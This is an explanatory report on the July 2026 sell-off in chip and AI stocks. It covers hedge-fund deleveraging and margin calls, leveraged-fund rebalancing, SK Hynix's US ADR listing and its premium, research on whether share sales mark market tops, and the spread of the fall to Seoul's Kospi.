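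Still, the timing of CXMT's debut fits the last part of the fall. Scott (2026), in *Chinese Chipmaker CXMT's Trading Debut Hammers Semiconductor And AI Stocks*, describes broad selling of US chip and AI shares that Monday, which he blames on the debut and another development in China. Large falls followed on Tuesday and Wednesday. But Sandisk, one of the heaviest losers, makes NAND storage, which CXMT does not. China's main NAND maker, Yangtze Memory Technologies, had already filed for its own share offering in May. Sandisk was also a favourite of a very large hedge fund that needed cash that week.

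### How selling fed on itself

A fund can be forced to sell shares that its manager thinks are cheap. This happens most easily when many funds hold the same shares and have borrowed to buy them.

Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. They often sell short as well as buy, meaning they borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. Prime brokers, which are divisions of large banks, lend hedge funds money and shares and handle their trades, so they can see what the funds are doing. Goldman Sachs regularly publishes summaries of its clients' trading. These are the best public record of the selling, though they cover only Goldman's own clients.

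Mackenzie (2026) reported in *Hedge funds dumped chip stocks for a fourth week* that, in the week to 3 July, technology was the US sector that Goldman's hedge-fund clients sold most, net of purchases, for the fourth week in a row. The same funds were buying energy, property and consumer-staples shares, in line with the rotation out of chips. They still had plenty left to sell, because their AI positions remained near record highs, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Hedge funds sold chip stocks for a fourth week*. A fund can sell shares for weeks and still have a position worth more than before if the price of its remaining shares has risen enough.

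By 20 July, Goldman's hedge fund clients had been net sellers of US technology shares in six of the previous eight weeks and had cut their positions by about 10%. That was the largest reduction since the bank's records began more than a decade earlier, according to *高盛称对冲基金以创纪录的速度抛售美国科技股* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In the week of 13 to 17 July, the funds both sold shares they owned and added to their short positions. Hedgeweek, a trade publication, links the selling to fears that large technology companies might slow their spending on AI.

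Goldman's figures don't fully match the fall in chip shares. Its clients sold mostly computer hardware, storage and IT services that week, and relatively little in semiconductors, yet the chip index lost about a tenth. The index had also reached its record midway through the four weeks of selling. Hedge funds are a large group of sellers, but other investors also affect prices.

In a Goldman Sachs interview on 22 July, Vincent Lin, who helps run the bank's team that analyses these data, called the selling a "healthy reset" in crowded trades. He did not think that hedge funds had lost faith in AI. The chip index then fell to about 11% below its 17 July close. This suggests that the funds had not finished selling, or that some were forced to sell, though Lin may still have been right about what they believed.

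#### Crowded trades and risk limits

A trade is crowded when many funds hold the same position. If one of them sells, the price falls and the others lose money, so some of them sell too. Goldman's second-quarter review of almost 1,000 hedge funds found this pattern. The AI shares that did best in the quarter were also the ones that funds had bought most of, and they fell furthest in July, according to 李 in *7月“血洗”后,对AI的信仰还在！*.

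Risk limits make a sell-off worse. Many funds decide how much of a share to hold based on how much its price tends to move. Suppose a fund will accept a loss of $20 million on an ordinary bad day. If chip shares lose 2% on such a day, it can hold $1 billion of them. If they begin to lose 4%, it can hold only $500 million and has to sell the other half, whatever its manager thinks of the companies. Its sales may then make prices swing more and push other funds to their limits.

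Such a rule responds to the size of price swings, not their direction. Chip shares swung widely both ways in June, so funds with such limits would have had a reason to cut their holdings before July, even though prices were near their record. This could help explain why hedge funds were selling in June while the index was still rising.

In 2026 some hedge funds owned chip shares and were short of software companies. When they reduced their risk by closing both positions at once, they sold chip shares and bought back the software shares they had shorted, which pushed chips down and software up. Some of what looked like investors switching from chips to software in early July may have been funds closing these positions.

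#### A forced seller

Borrowing magnifies a fund's losses and can force it to sell shares when prices fall. A fund with $10 billion of its own money might borrow another $10 billion and buy $20 billion of shares. If the shares fall by 25%, they are worth $15 billion. The fund still owes $10 billion, so only $5 billion of its own money is left. If the lender requires at least half of the portfolio to be the fund's own money, it will demand that the fund make up the shortfall, which is known as a margin call. The fund then has to find more cash or sell $5 billion of shares to repay part of the loan.

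Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, faced such calls in late July. Aschenbrenner, who was 25, had become well known for a series of essays arguing that AI would need vast amounts of computing power, and he built the fund around that idea. The fund returned 439% in the first half of 2026, according to 财联社's *华尔街“AI股神”，据传卷入强平风暴* (2026), which puts it at $45 billion in early July. Faber's *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (2026) describes it as a $24 billion fund at the end of the month.

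Situational Awareness's four largest holdings at the end of March were Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave, all of which fell by more than 35% in July. Sandisk fell 55%, from $2,273 on 30 June to $1,015 on 29 July. A fund that held only Sandisk, and had borrowed a dollar for every dollar of its own, would have lost everything. Situational Awareness also lost money on its short positions in software companies such as Adobe, whose shares rose.

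Fortune (2026) reported that the fund sold shares to meet its banks' demands for more collateral, and that these sales lowered prices further. In a letter to investors, Aschenbrenner compared this to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability". He also asked them for more money, because he thought the sell-off had created one of the most attractive opportunities since early 2025.

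The selling ended before trading opened on Thursday 30 July, when the investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares at more than 10% below their market price. Citadel took only the part of the portfolio that the fund had financed with borrowed money, according to *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026). The shares in that portfolio jumped after the news came out.

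This rebound is probably the clearest evidence that forced selling mattered. The supply of memory chips hadn't changed overnight, but investors no longer had to fear that a forced seller would unload its shares on the open market. Strong results from Amazon and Microsoft around that time may also have contributed to the rebound. 财联社 reported that the fund had about $16 billion of listed shares left, roughly 1% of SK Hynix's market value in June. Sales of that size could easily push down the share price of a smaller company such as Nebius, but could hardly bring down the whole chip industry. The fund probably had a larger effect through other investors, who followed its trades closely and could sell first if they guessed that it was in trouble.

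Other funds were in difficulty too. Subhani reports that large institutional investors, including leading US hedge funds, cut their technology holdings at an unprecedented pace in the last week of July, but gives no figure for the week. Asian hedge funds that buy some shares and short others lost an average of 18.6% from the start of July to the 28th, according to Goldman's prime brokers, quoted in Hedgeweek's *Asia long-short hedge funds on course for worst monthly losses, says Goldman* (2026). Technology funds of the same type lost more than 10% in July, excluding Situational Awareness. Nikolaos Panigirtzoglou, a strategist at JPMorgan, inferred from these losses that other funds had probably been forced to sell chip and memory shares too, 第一财经 reported. Funds rarely announce margin calls, so he had to rely on their losses as evidence. Many small investors in Seoul had also bought shares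 with borrowed money and were at risk of being forced to sell.

#### Leveraged funds

Leveraged exchange-traded funds, which ordinary investors can buy as easily as shares, also have to sell after a fall. A two-times fund is designed to move twice as much each day as the index or share it follows, so it needs to hold $2 of exposure for every $1 of investors' money. It has to restore that ratio after each day's trading.

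Take a two-times chip fund with $1 billion of assets on a day when chip shares fall 10%:

| | Investors' money | Exposure to chip shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | 2 |
| After the fall | $0.8 billion | $1.8 billion | 2.25 |
| After selling $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.6 billion | 2 |

The fund loses $0.2 billion on its shares, and this comes entirely out of its investors' money. It now has too much exposure for its size and must sell another $0.2 billion. In general,

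amount to sell = L(L − 1) × assets × fall

where L is the fund's multiple. For the two-times fund this is 2 × 1 × $1 billion × 0.10 = $0.2 billion. A three-times fund of the same size would have to sell $0.6 billion, because 3 × 2 is 6. The formula also works for inverse funds, which rise when shares fall. For a fund that moves one times in the opposite direction, L is −1, and (−1) × (−2) is again 2. It has to increase its bet against chips after a fall, so it sells as well.

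By the same formula, the hedge fund with $10 billion of borrowed money had to sell $5 billion (2 × 1 × $10 billion × 0.25). But a hedge fund can wait until its lender makes a margin call, or raise new money. A leveraged fund has to adjust every day, usually near the end of trading, and other traders can roughly predict its trades. It has to buy after a rise. When chip shares rose by about 8% on 30 July, a two-times fund with $1 billion would have bought around $0.16 billion, which added a little to the rebound.

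Leveraged funds have to sell when chip shares fall, so they must have made the bad days in July somewhat worse. How much worse is unknown, because it depends on the funds' size, which the hedge-fund figures from Goldman and JPMorgan do not show. On 29 July, when the chip index fell by about 5.3%, two-times funds would have needed some $47 billion of assets to generate $5 billion of sales, and three-times funds about $16 billion. A press release, *Global Hedge Funds Rotate from AI Infrastructure to AI Monetization in July* (2026), mentions investors trimming leveraged semiconductor exposure over the month, but those were investors' choices, separate from the funds' automatic sales.

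### Which causes have the best evidence?

From strongest to weakest, the evidence supports the proposed causes in roughly this order:

1. Selling by crowded and indebted hedge funds. Prime brokers recorded it, one very large fund is known to have sold under pressure from its lenders, and prices jumped when that pressure ended. It explains the depth of the fall in late July much better than its beginning, because margin calls only come after losses.
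2. Profit-taking, together with doubts about how long the extraordinary profits in memory would last. This fits the falls from late June onwards and the shares that fell most. The evidence is mostly indirect, and it would look similar if investors had sold for other reasons.
3. CXMT's debut. More supply is a real threat to memory makers, and large falls followed within two days. But the company's plans were already public, and the forced selling happened in the same week.
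4. Kimi K3. It probably contributed to one very bad day in Asia. American chip shares barely reacted on the day and rose strongly soon afterwards.
5. TSMC's results. TSMC's own shares fell, but higher spending by a chipmaker should have helped its suppliers, and they fell too.
6. Expectations of a rate rise in September. These hardly changed between 23 June and 17 July, while the chip index lost more than an eighth of its value.

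## Was SK Hynix's US listing a sign of the top?

On 9 July 2026, a week into the July slide, SK Hynix sold $26.5 billion of new shares to investors in the United States. Some commentators took this as a sign that memory stocks had peaked, on the theory that companies sell shares when they think the price is too high. The theory worked fairly well for SK Hynix itself, since its Seoul shares traded on 3 December at less than half their June record. But that record came two weeks before the sale, and the company began planning the listing when its shares traded at less than a third of what the new buyers paid.

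### The deal

SK Hynix issued 17.79 million new shares to back the ADRs, and Citibank, the depositary bank, issued ten ADRs for each share. The buyers paid $149 per ADR, or $1,490 for a whole share. SK hynix's *Prospectus* (2026) puts the total number of shares after the sale at 728.9 million, so

money raised = 177.9 million × $149 ≈ $26.5 billion

value of the company = 728.9 million × $1,490 ≈ $1.09 trillion

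part of the company sold = 17.79 million ÷ 728.9 million ≈ 2.4%

SK Hynix's listing was the largest first share sale in the US by a foreign company, according to *Memory chip giant SK Hynix jumps nearly 13% in Wall Street debut* (Troise, 2026). Alibaba set the previous record in 2014. Only SpaceX, a month earlier, had raised more in a US share sale.

On 24 June, SK Hynix's board approved a sale of up to $29.4 billion, Lee (2026) reported in *SK hynix to raise up to $29.4 bil. via Nasdaq ADR offering*. The company sold every share the board had allowed, but the share price had dropped in the meantime, so it raised less. It could not easily make up the difference by selling more shares, because South Korean law requires its largest shareholder, SK Square, to keep at least 20% of the company.

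Demand looked strong. The ADRs sold for 3% more than the shares' closing price in Seoul that day, according to Renaissance Capital's *SK hynix prices US IPO at $149* (2026), and unnamed sources told reporters that investors had ordered more than seven times the amount on offer. Order totals like this usually overstate demand, because investors who expect to get only part of their order ask for more than they want.

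Three large "cornerstone" investors had said in advance that they might buy up to $7 billion of the shares between them, about 26% of the deal. They were the Scottish fund manager Baillie Gifford, the US investment firm Coatue, and Situational Awareness, the hedge fund that had to sell most of its listed shares three weeks later. They were not obliged to buy, but a well-known name on a prospectus can encourage others to invest.

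SK Hynix planned to spend the money on factories and equipment:

| Project | Planned spending (trillion won) | By |
|---|---|---|
| First chip factory at Yongin, without its equipment | 26.6 | End of 2030 |
| Packaging plant at Cheongju | 18.9 | End of 2030 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet scanners, which print the finest circuits | 11.9 | December 2027 |

The total is 57.4 trillion won. The sale brought in about 40 trillion won after fees, at the exchange rate in the prospectus, and the company expected to pay for the rest from profits and borrowing.

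### The record fall on 13 July

The ADRs began trading on Friday 10 July at $170 and closed at $168.01, 12.8% above the offer price. Seoul had already closed for the weekend, so Korean investors could not respond until Monday. The shares fell 15.4% in Seoul that day despite the ADRs' gain over the offer price, leaving the company worth $875 billion. Advisor Perspectives' *SK Hynix Shares Plunge Most on Record in Deepening Korea Selloff* (2026), a Bloomberg report, calls this the largest one-day fall in the shares' history, while Reuters called it the largest in nearly two decades. The Kospi lost 9% the same day.

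Profit-taking was the most common explanation. The shares had more than tripled since the start of the year, and many investors had bought them in the hope that a US listing would raise the price further. After the listing, they had less reason to keep them. Chan H Lee of Petra Capital Management, a hedge fund in Seoul, told Bloomberg that the success of the listing had already been largely reflected in the price, and that nothing fundamental had changed.

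Others pointed to profits. The brokerage Korea Investment & Securities estimated that SK Hynix's operating profit for the second quarter might come in 8% below the average forecast, because prices of ordinary memory were rising faster than HBM prices. SK Hynix is famous for its HBM, and makers that sold less of it were gaining more from the shortage. Ryu Young-ho of NH Investment & Securities also said that shipments of HBM4, the newest generation, had not grown as much as investors expected, according to Yang, Hunter and Chauhan in *SK Hynix plunges after Nasdaq debut as memory chip euphoria cools*.

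An 8% shortfall in one quarter would be about 3 trillion won, or $2 billion, at the first quarter's level of profit, while the company lost around $160 billion of market value in a day. The estimate could explain a loss that large only if investors took it as a sign of much lower profits for years to come. Some investors had other reasons to expect such a drop in profits. After trading resumed from a halt that morning, Korean shares fell further when President Lee Jae Myung repeated that the government would help speed up construction of new chip factories, which would add to supply.

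Traders also described a switch from the Seoul shares into the new ADRs. Foreign investors, who would be the most likely to switch, sold 1.7 trillion won ($1.1 billion) of Kospi shares that day, mostly SK Hynix. Sales can reduce a company's market value by much more than the value of the shares sold, so some switching probably added to the fall. But it probably wasn't the main cause, because switching should have pushed the ADRs up, and they fell about 9%. The American memory makers Micron and Sandisk also fell, by 6.4% and 8.4% in early trading.

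Automatic selling may have been larger than either. A two-times leveraged fund in Hong Kong that tracks SK Hynix's shares, run by CSOP, had grown to more than $17 billion, according to *How SK Hynix just pulled off the second-largest U.S. share sale* (Gordon, 2026). Even at half that size on 13 July, a 15.4% fall would have forced the fund to cut its exposure by about $2.6 billion, more than twice what foreign investors sold in the whole Kospi. Margin calls were also likely, according to Morningstar's analyst note *SK Hynix*, because small investors had borrowed unprecedented amounts to buy the shares.

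### Why the ADRs cost more than the shares

Ten SK Hynix ADRs give their holder the same claim on profits as one share in Seoul. The depositary bank passes on dividends in dollars, after fees, and holders can tell it how to vote. If investors could freely exchange shares and ADRs in both directions, the two prices would stay close together. Suppose a share cost $1,200 in Seoul and ten ADRs cost $1,500 in New York. A trader could buy the share, exchange it for ADRs, sell them and keep $300, less costs. Repeated trades of this kind, called arbitrage, would narrow the gap by raising the price in Seoul and lowering it in New York.

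Holders of SK Hynix's ADRs can freely convert them into Seoul shares, but converting shares into ADRs requires approval from regulators. The ADRs therefore can't stay much cheaper than the shares, because traders would buy them, convert them and sell the shares in Seoul. They can stay more expensive, because nobody can easily create more of them. In July the ADRs represented 2.4% of the company, and American investors who could not or did not want to trade in Seoul had to compete for them.

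The gap changed quickly in the first days. The second row below comes from the price moves in the two cities and ignores changes in the exchange rate. *How closely will SK hynix's ADRs track its Seoul-listed shares?* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures for the peak and 14 July, and Yang and colleagues give the one in between.

| When | How much more the ADRs cost |
|---|---|
| Sale price, 9 July | 3% |
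| Close of the first day in New York, 10 July | about 17% |
| Peak on 13 July | about 37% |
| Early New York trading, 13 July | 25.6% |
| 14 July | 19% |

James Mackintosh, a columnist at The Wall Street Journal, saw the premium as another sign that AI stocks were overheating. He put it at between 16% and 51% in the first two weeks, according to Financial News' *U.S. WSJ Warns of Premium on SK hynix ADRs* (2026). He was right that buyers were paying a lot for convenience, and that they would lose twice if chip shares fell and the premium vanished. But the premium jumped to 37% because the Seoul shares had collapsed overnight, before the ADRs opened, so a high premium can also reflect panic in Seoul.

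TSMC's ADRs have a similar structure, and their history suggests that a premium is a poor guide to when prices will fall. By Mackintosh's figures, TSMC's premium stayed around 3% from 2010 to 2020 and has averaged 15% since ChatGPT came out in 2022. An investor who took the higher premium as a warning would have missed most of the AI rally.

Even without free exchange, trading and new issuance limit the gap. Large international funds can buy in either city, and more of them will choose Seoul as the gap grows. Hedge funds can buy the Seoul shares and short the ADRs, betting that the prices will converge, but this is risky. A fund that did so with the share at $1,200 and ten ADRs at $1,500 would lose $312 per share if the premium rose from 25% to 51% while the Seoul price stayed the same. The company could also issue more ADRs, which would hurt investors who had paid the premium.

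### Prices after July

By about 13 August the ADRs had recovered to $167.95, six cents below their first-day close, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SKHY Archives*. People who had bought at $149 were still 13% ahead. Investors in Seoul were doing much worse:

| Date | Seoul share price (won) | Compared with 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June (all-time high) | 2,987,000 | +37% |
| 9 July (ADR sale) | 2,186,000 | – |
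| 19 August (price in the buyback plan) | 1,660,000 | −24% |
| 1 September | 1,693,000 | −23% |
| 27 October | 1,374,000 | −37% |
| 30 November | 1,237,000 | −43% |
| 3 December | 1,337,000 | −39% |

Financial News (2026) reports the record high. *SK Hynix-Aktie +11%* (2026) reports the November price, which followed a one-day jump of 11.4%, so the shares had closed at about 1.11 million won the Friday before. *SK Hynix-Aktie +3,6%* (2026) gives the December price and links that day's gain to record South Korean chip exports in November.

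Americans lost less than the table suggests, because the won rose against the dollar. A dollar bought about 1,540 won in early July and about 1,330 in late October. At the October rate, a tenth of a Seoul share was worth about $100 on 3 December. For the original buyers to break even, the ADRs would have had to trade at a premium of nearly 50%, close to the highest premium in July.

But the company's profits rose. Its third-quarter operating profit was 83.3 trillion won, more than twice the first quarter's, on revenue of 104.6 trillion won (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix pledges to return $75 bil. to shareholders*). The results beat forecasts, so July's worries about earnings were wrong, at least for those months. At its 27 October share price, the company was worth about 1,000 trillion won, only three times its annualized third-quarter operating profit. Investors evidently did not expect such profits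 to last. SK Hynix said that its DRAM, including HBM, was sold out through 2029, but also that long-term agreements covered only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

### The case that big share sales mark tops

A company that sells new shares gives the buyers part of its future profits in return for cash. Its managers know more about those profits than the buyers do. If the managers think the shares are worth less than the market price, selling is a good deal for the existing shareholders, so a wave of share sales could mean that many managers think prices are too high.

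Before the listing, Rob Isbitts, a columnist and former investment adviser, applied to SK Hynix what he called a "conspiracy theory" that companies go to market when they see that their chance to raise a lot of money is about to end (Barchart, 2026). He added that SK Hynix would use the cash to build factories at what could be the peak of the memory cycle, and so help cause the next glut. On the day of the debut, Thomas Hayes of Great Hill Capital, a New York investment firm, similarly said that the company and its bankers were "seeing excessive valuations" and wanted to take advantage, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix shares jump in marquee US debut as AI euphoria persists* (2026). Dan Coatsworth of the British broker AJ Bell disagreed. The strong demand for the shares suggested to him that the memory rally had paused rather than peaked.

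Academic research gives the theory some support. In *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns* (2000), Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler measured how much of the money US companies raised each year came from selling shares rather than borrowing. Between 1928 and 1997, the stock market tended to do poorly in the year after companies raised a high proportion of their money from shares. It lost money on average after the years when that proportion was highest.

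In *The Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings*, Jay Ritter (1991) tracked 1,526 companies that went public in the US between 1975 and 1984. Investors who bought at the end of the first day of trading earned about 34% over the next three years, compared with about 62% on similar companies that were already listed. Companies that went public in the busiest years for IPOs did worst. SK Hynix had been listed in Seoul for decades, so it is closer to the established companies that Tim Loughran and Ritter (1995) studied in *The New Issues Puzzle*. Those companies sold new shares between 1970 and 1990 and returned only 7% a year over the following five years, well below similar companies that had not sold any.

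These patterns don't prove that managers can foresee a fall. Companies sell more shares as prices rise because each share brings in more. Even if prices moved entirely at random, anyone looking back would therefore find a cluster of share sales around the highest point. Alexander Butler, Gustavo Grullon and James Weston (2005) argued that this effect, known as pseudo market timing, explains Baker and Wurgler's result. Baker, Wurgler and Ryan Taliaferro replied in 2006 that the effect was much too small to explain it.

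### How well does SK Hynix fit?

The timing fits only if the signal was the board's approval of the sale on 24 June, one day before the shares reached their all-time high. An investor who sold on that news would have done very well. But the company had disclosed in December 2025 that it was considering a US listing, and it filed with the US regulator on 24 March, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix Accelerates U.S. Listing... Evolving from K-Memory to Global AI Company* (2026). The highest closing price was 651,000 won in the last quarter of 2025 and 1,099,000 won in the first quarter of 2026. Investors who sold on either announcement would have missed a large gain, even measured to December 2026, after the falls. Those who waited for the debut would have sold after the shares had already lost about a quarter of their value.

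SK Hynix may still have timed the listing to the market, even though it started the process early. In March it said its final decision would depend on market conditions, so it could have waited or withdrawn if the price had been poor.

SK Hynix's case for needing the money is weaker than it looks. The company planned to spend 20.1 trillion won on the two factories in 2026 and 2027, and the scanners bring the total to 32 trillion won, less than the sale raised. The Yongin figure excludes equipment, which is expensive, but the company's first-quarter net profit alone was about $26.5 billion, as much as the sale raised.

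Selling shares was also a costly way to raise cash if the company believed its own forecasts. The shares were listed at about 5.8 times the coming year's expected profit, so each dollar new shareholders paid bought a claim on about 17 cents of profit a year. SK Hynix had little debt and could almost certainly have borrowed at much less than 17%. Managers who sell shares on such terms may doubt that the profits will last. They could also be wary of debt, because heavy debts forced the company to accept bailouts from its creditors and the South Korean government before SK Group bought it in 2012.

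SK Hynix's stated aim was to narrow the valuation gap with Micron, whose shares traded at about 7 times expected profit, by making its own shares easier for Americans to buy. HSBC's analysts thought the listing could raise the company's value by as much as 20%. Only 2.4% of the company was for sale, so even if the ADRs sold for a fifth less than they were worth, existing shareholders would lose about 0.5%. The sale could therefore have been worthwhile even at a low price if it raised the value of the remaining shares.

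SK Hynix's later actions are probably better evidence than its earlier statements. On 19 August, less than six weeks after the sale, it announced that it would spend 40 trillion won to buy back 24.07 million of its own shares (Nam, *SK hynix to buy back $28.6 bil. worth of shares*, 2026). It finished on 21 October, four weeks early (EconoTimes, *SK hynix Completes 40 Trillion Won Buyback, Plans Share Cancellation*, 2026). The company had sold 17.79 million shares in July, and it bought back 35% more shares for about the same amount. In October it raised its planned payments to shareholders for 2026 to 100 trillion won, two and a half times what the sale had brought in. It also dropped a plan to list Solidigm, its American storage subsidiary, because chip stocks had become too volatile.

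Baker and Wurgler's theory predicts that companies will sell shares when they are expensive and buy them back when they are cheap, but SK Hynix's timing was not especially good. It called its shares undervalued in August, when they cost 1.66 million won each, and by 3 December they had fallen 19%. Its managers seem to have judged that 2.2 million won was a good price to sell at without knowing where the price would go next. They were also under pressure from shareholders, who were disappointed in July that the company had no firm plan to pay out more of its profits.

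Isbitts's point about factories is weaker. SK Hynix began building the Yongin factory in February 2025, long before the listing, and could have paid for it without the new shareholders' money. The industry's building plans created a real risk of a glut, which would have existed without the ADRs.

As for the wider market, Baker and Wurgler's measure is the proportion of all the money companies raise that comes from selling shares, so one sale can't show whether it is high. US stock-market debuts raised $104.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but SpaceX accounted for $75 billion of that, and there were only 48 debuts. Large technology companies were also borrowing heavily, which lowers the proportion from shares. Record-breaking sales have happened both near market peaks and well before them. The private-equity firm Blackstone went public in June 2007, a few months before US shares peaked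 ahead of the financial crisis, while Alibaba's record sale in 2014 came in the middle of a rise that lasted for years.

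## How did the fall spread to Seoul and emerging markets?

South Korean shares fell further in July 2026 than American chip shares. The Kospi's lowest close, on 30 July, was 39% below its June record, while the PHLX Semiconductor Index fell 29% from peak to low. The Kospi fell further mainly because two memory-chip makers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, dominate it. Many small investors had also borrowed money to bet on the two companies. Shares in Taiwan and Japan, which also have large chip industries, fell less, and mainland Chinese shares barely moved on one of Seoul's worst days.

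### Two companies in one index

Samsung and SK Hynix accounted for more than 60% of the Kospi's market value in mid-July, according to Lee (2026), in *KOSPI tumbles below 7,000 in 'Black Monday' sell-off*. The index weights companies by their value, so its daily change is roughly the sum of each company's weight multiplied by its price change. Suppose each of the two makes up 30% of the index. If both fall by 10% and no other share moves, then

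change in the Kospi = 0.30 × (−10%) + 0.30 × (−10%) = −6%

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how far other Korean companies' shares fell on the bad days. On 13 July, the first day of trading in Seoul after SK Hynix's New York debut, SK Hynix lost 15.4% and Samsung 10.7%. Those two falls alone would have lowered the Kospi by about 7.8%. The index fell 8.95%, so the remaining companies must have lost around 3% on average. By the same method, they lost about 6% on 28 July and 4% on 29 July. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge 6 pct, trigger consecutive trading halts* (2026) reports prices consistent with the last estimate. On 29 July, Hyundai Motor fell 2.9%, the battery maker LG Energy Solution 4.3% and the defence company Hanwha Aerospace 7.4%.

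Concentration therefore explains most of the Kospi's fall, but not why so many other shares fell. Over the whole month, 62% of the companies in the Kospi lost value, according to IANS's *7 in 10 S. Korean stocks fall in July* (2026). The Kosdaq, a separate market for smaller companies that includes neither of the two giants, lost 21.4%, almost as much as the Kospi. Some companies had their own troubles. The biotechnology firm Kolon TissueGene, for example, lost 86% after a disappointing drug trial. But three-quarters of Kosdaq shares fell, so some investors were probably selling whatever they could to cover losses on chips.

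Outside Korea, index concentration had a weaker effect. TSMC is by far the largest company in Taiwan's main index, the TAIEX. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are also among the largest members of the MSCI Emerging Markets index, which many international funds follow. On the morning of 31 July, the Kospi was up 17%, according to 每日经济新闻's *韩国KOSPI指数涨幅扩大至17%，SK海力士涨超29%，三星电子涨逾26%* (2026), and another of the newspaper's headlines put the MSCI index up 5%, its biggest jump since April. For Korean shares alone to have caused that rise, they would have had to make up about 29% of the index. Their actual weight was probably lower, because chip shares elsewhere were rising too. Even so, anyone invested in an ordinary emerging-market fund had sizeable exposure to memory chips.

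### The Kospi in July

| Date | Close | Change | News around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July | 7,656.31 | −4.9% | Samsung reported record profits |
| 13 July | 6,806.93 | −9.0% | SK Hynix had just listed in New York |
| 28 July | 6,023.63 | −10.8% | CXMT had listed in Shanghai the day before |
| 29 July | 5,663.24 | −6.0% | SK Hynix's profits missed forecasts |
| 30 July | 5,593.56 | −1.2% | Samsung held an upbeat call with investors |
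| 31 July | 6,595.45 | +17.9% | Amazon and Microsoft had reported strong cloud sales |

By 27 July, before the two worst days of that week, Korean shares had lost about 2,000 trillion won ($1.4 trillion) of market value in little more than a month, according to 김 (2026) in *코스피, 7월 20% 급락에 시총도 급감…한 달 새 2000조 증발*. Two days later the Kospi was on course for the worst month in its history. Lee (2026) reported in *KOSPI rockets 18% in record-breaking rally* that the rebound on 31 July was the index's largest one-day gain on record and only its second of more than 10%, after one in October 2008. The rebound kept July from becoming the index's worst month ever, but it still ended the month down 22.2%, its worst since October 2008.

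The Kospi had gained 101% in the first half of the year, according to 김 (2026), in *7월 급락장에 속수무책⋯주식 10개 중 7개 녹아내렸다*, so even at its low on 30 July it was still about 33% higher than at the end of 2025. Over the same period, SK Hynix's shares had roughly doubled and Samsung's had risen about 70%. But the Kospi had not closed so low since early April, so anyone who had bought the index after that was losing money.

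#### How the trading halts worked

The Korea Exchange has two automatic curbs on trading. A "sidecar" stops computer-driven program trading for five minutes when Kospi futures move by 5% in either direction and stay there for a minute. A circuit breaker stops all trading for 20 minutes when the index has fallen by more than 8%, and a ten-minute auction then sets a single price at which trading restarts. The exchange can halt trading again if the fall reaches 15%, and at 20% it closes the market for the day.

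The exchange used a circuit breaker on 26 June and again on 13, 28 and 29 July. It had never before halted the main market on two consecutive days. Yonhap counts the 29 July halt as the eighth of the year, while 华尔街见闻 counts it as the ninth.

The Kospi kept falling after trading was halted on 29 July, even though a halt gives buyers time to look for bargains and brokers time to collect money from their clients. Trading stopped at about 12:31 p.m. with the index down 8%. By 1:23 p.m., less than half an hour after the reopening auction should have ended, it was down 12.3%, according to สำนักข่าวอินโฟเควสท์ (2026), a Thai news agency. It then recovered about half of its loss before the close.

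### Did the fall start in Seoul or New York?

The stock markets in Seoul and New York are never open at the same time. Seoul closes in the middle of the American night, and New York opens in the late evening in Korea, so traders in each market start the day by reacting to the other's latest session. The table shows the Kospi's move between the chip index's moves in the sessions before and after it.

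| Date in Seoul | Chip index, session before | Kospi | Chip index, session after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | Rose to a record | nearly −10% | −7.9% |
| 28 July | −2.2% | −10.8% | −4.5% |
| 29 July | −4.5% | −6.0% | −5.3% |
| 30 July | −5.3% | −1.2% | about +8% |
| 31 July | about +8% | +17.9% | Opened 5% higher, then turned negative |

The American index had just set a record when Seoul fell on 23 June, so Seoul clearly fell first. Seoul also fell several hours before New York on 7 July. But the heavy losses of 1 and 2 July were mainly American. The chip index lost 11.4% in those two days, while the Kospi lost only about 5% between the end of June and 6 July.

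The late-July fall is harder to trace. World Socialist Web Site's *Major global selloff in chip stocks* (2026) describes a decline centred in South Korea that then reached Wall Street. That order is right for 28 July but leaves out the day before. CXMT made its debut in Shanghai on Monday 27 July, and American chip shares fell that evening, Korean time. The chip index fell 2.2%, which looks too small to have caused a crash in Seoul, but memory shares fell much further, with Sandisk down 11%. Since the Kospi is largely an index of memory makers, Sandisk was probably a better guide than the chip index to what would happen in Seoul. The fall passed from Shanghai to New York, then to Seoul, and back to New York the next night.

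The order of the falls doesn't prove that each one caused the next. Investors everywhere were worried about AI spending and Chinese competition, so prices would fall first on whichever exchange opened first. Still, moves in Seoul were often several times larger than the American moves before them, and traders in New York saw them before their own market opened. *Seoul stocks plunge for 2nd day amid growing panic sell-off* (Lee, 2026) calls Korea a bellwether for global sentiment towards AI. If American investors read the Kospi that way, they could have mistaken forced selling by Koreans for news about AI.

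### Foreign investors and the won

*'Black Tuesday'* (Lee, 2026) reports that foreign investors led the selling on 28 July and that small Korean investors bought almost as much as foreigners sold. The next day, the small investors were the main sellers. The table shows each group's purchases minus its sales, in trillions of won.

| Date | Foreign investors | Korean institutions | Korean small investors |
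|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | −4.98 | +0.64 | +4.32 |
| 29 July | −0.76 | +3.61 | −2.93 |
| 31 July | +7.22 | +1.18 | −8.25 |
| 3 August | −2.84 | −1.95 | +4.65 |

On 31 July foreigners bought more than they had sold on 28 and 29 July combined, so the selling on those two days did not start a lasting flight from Korea. Small investors used the rebound to sell. Han Ji-young, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, had thought this might happen because the Kospi had failed to hold a gain of more than 5% on 30 July. Many people with losses seemed to be waiting for a better price to sell at.

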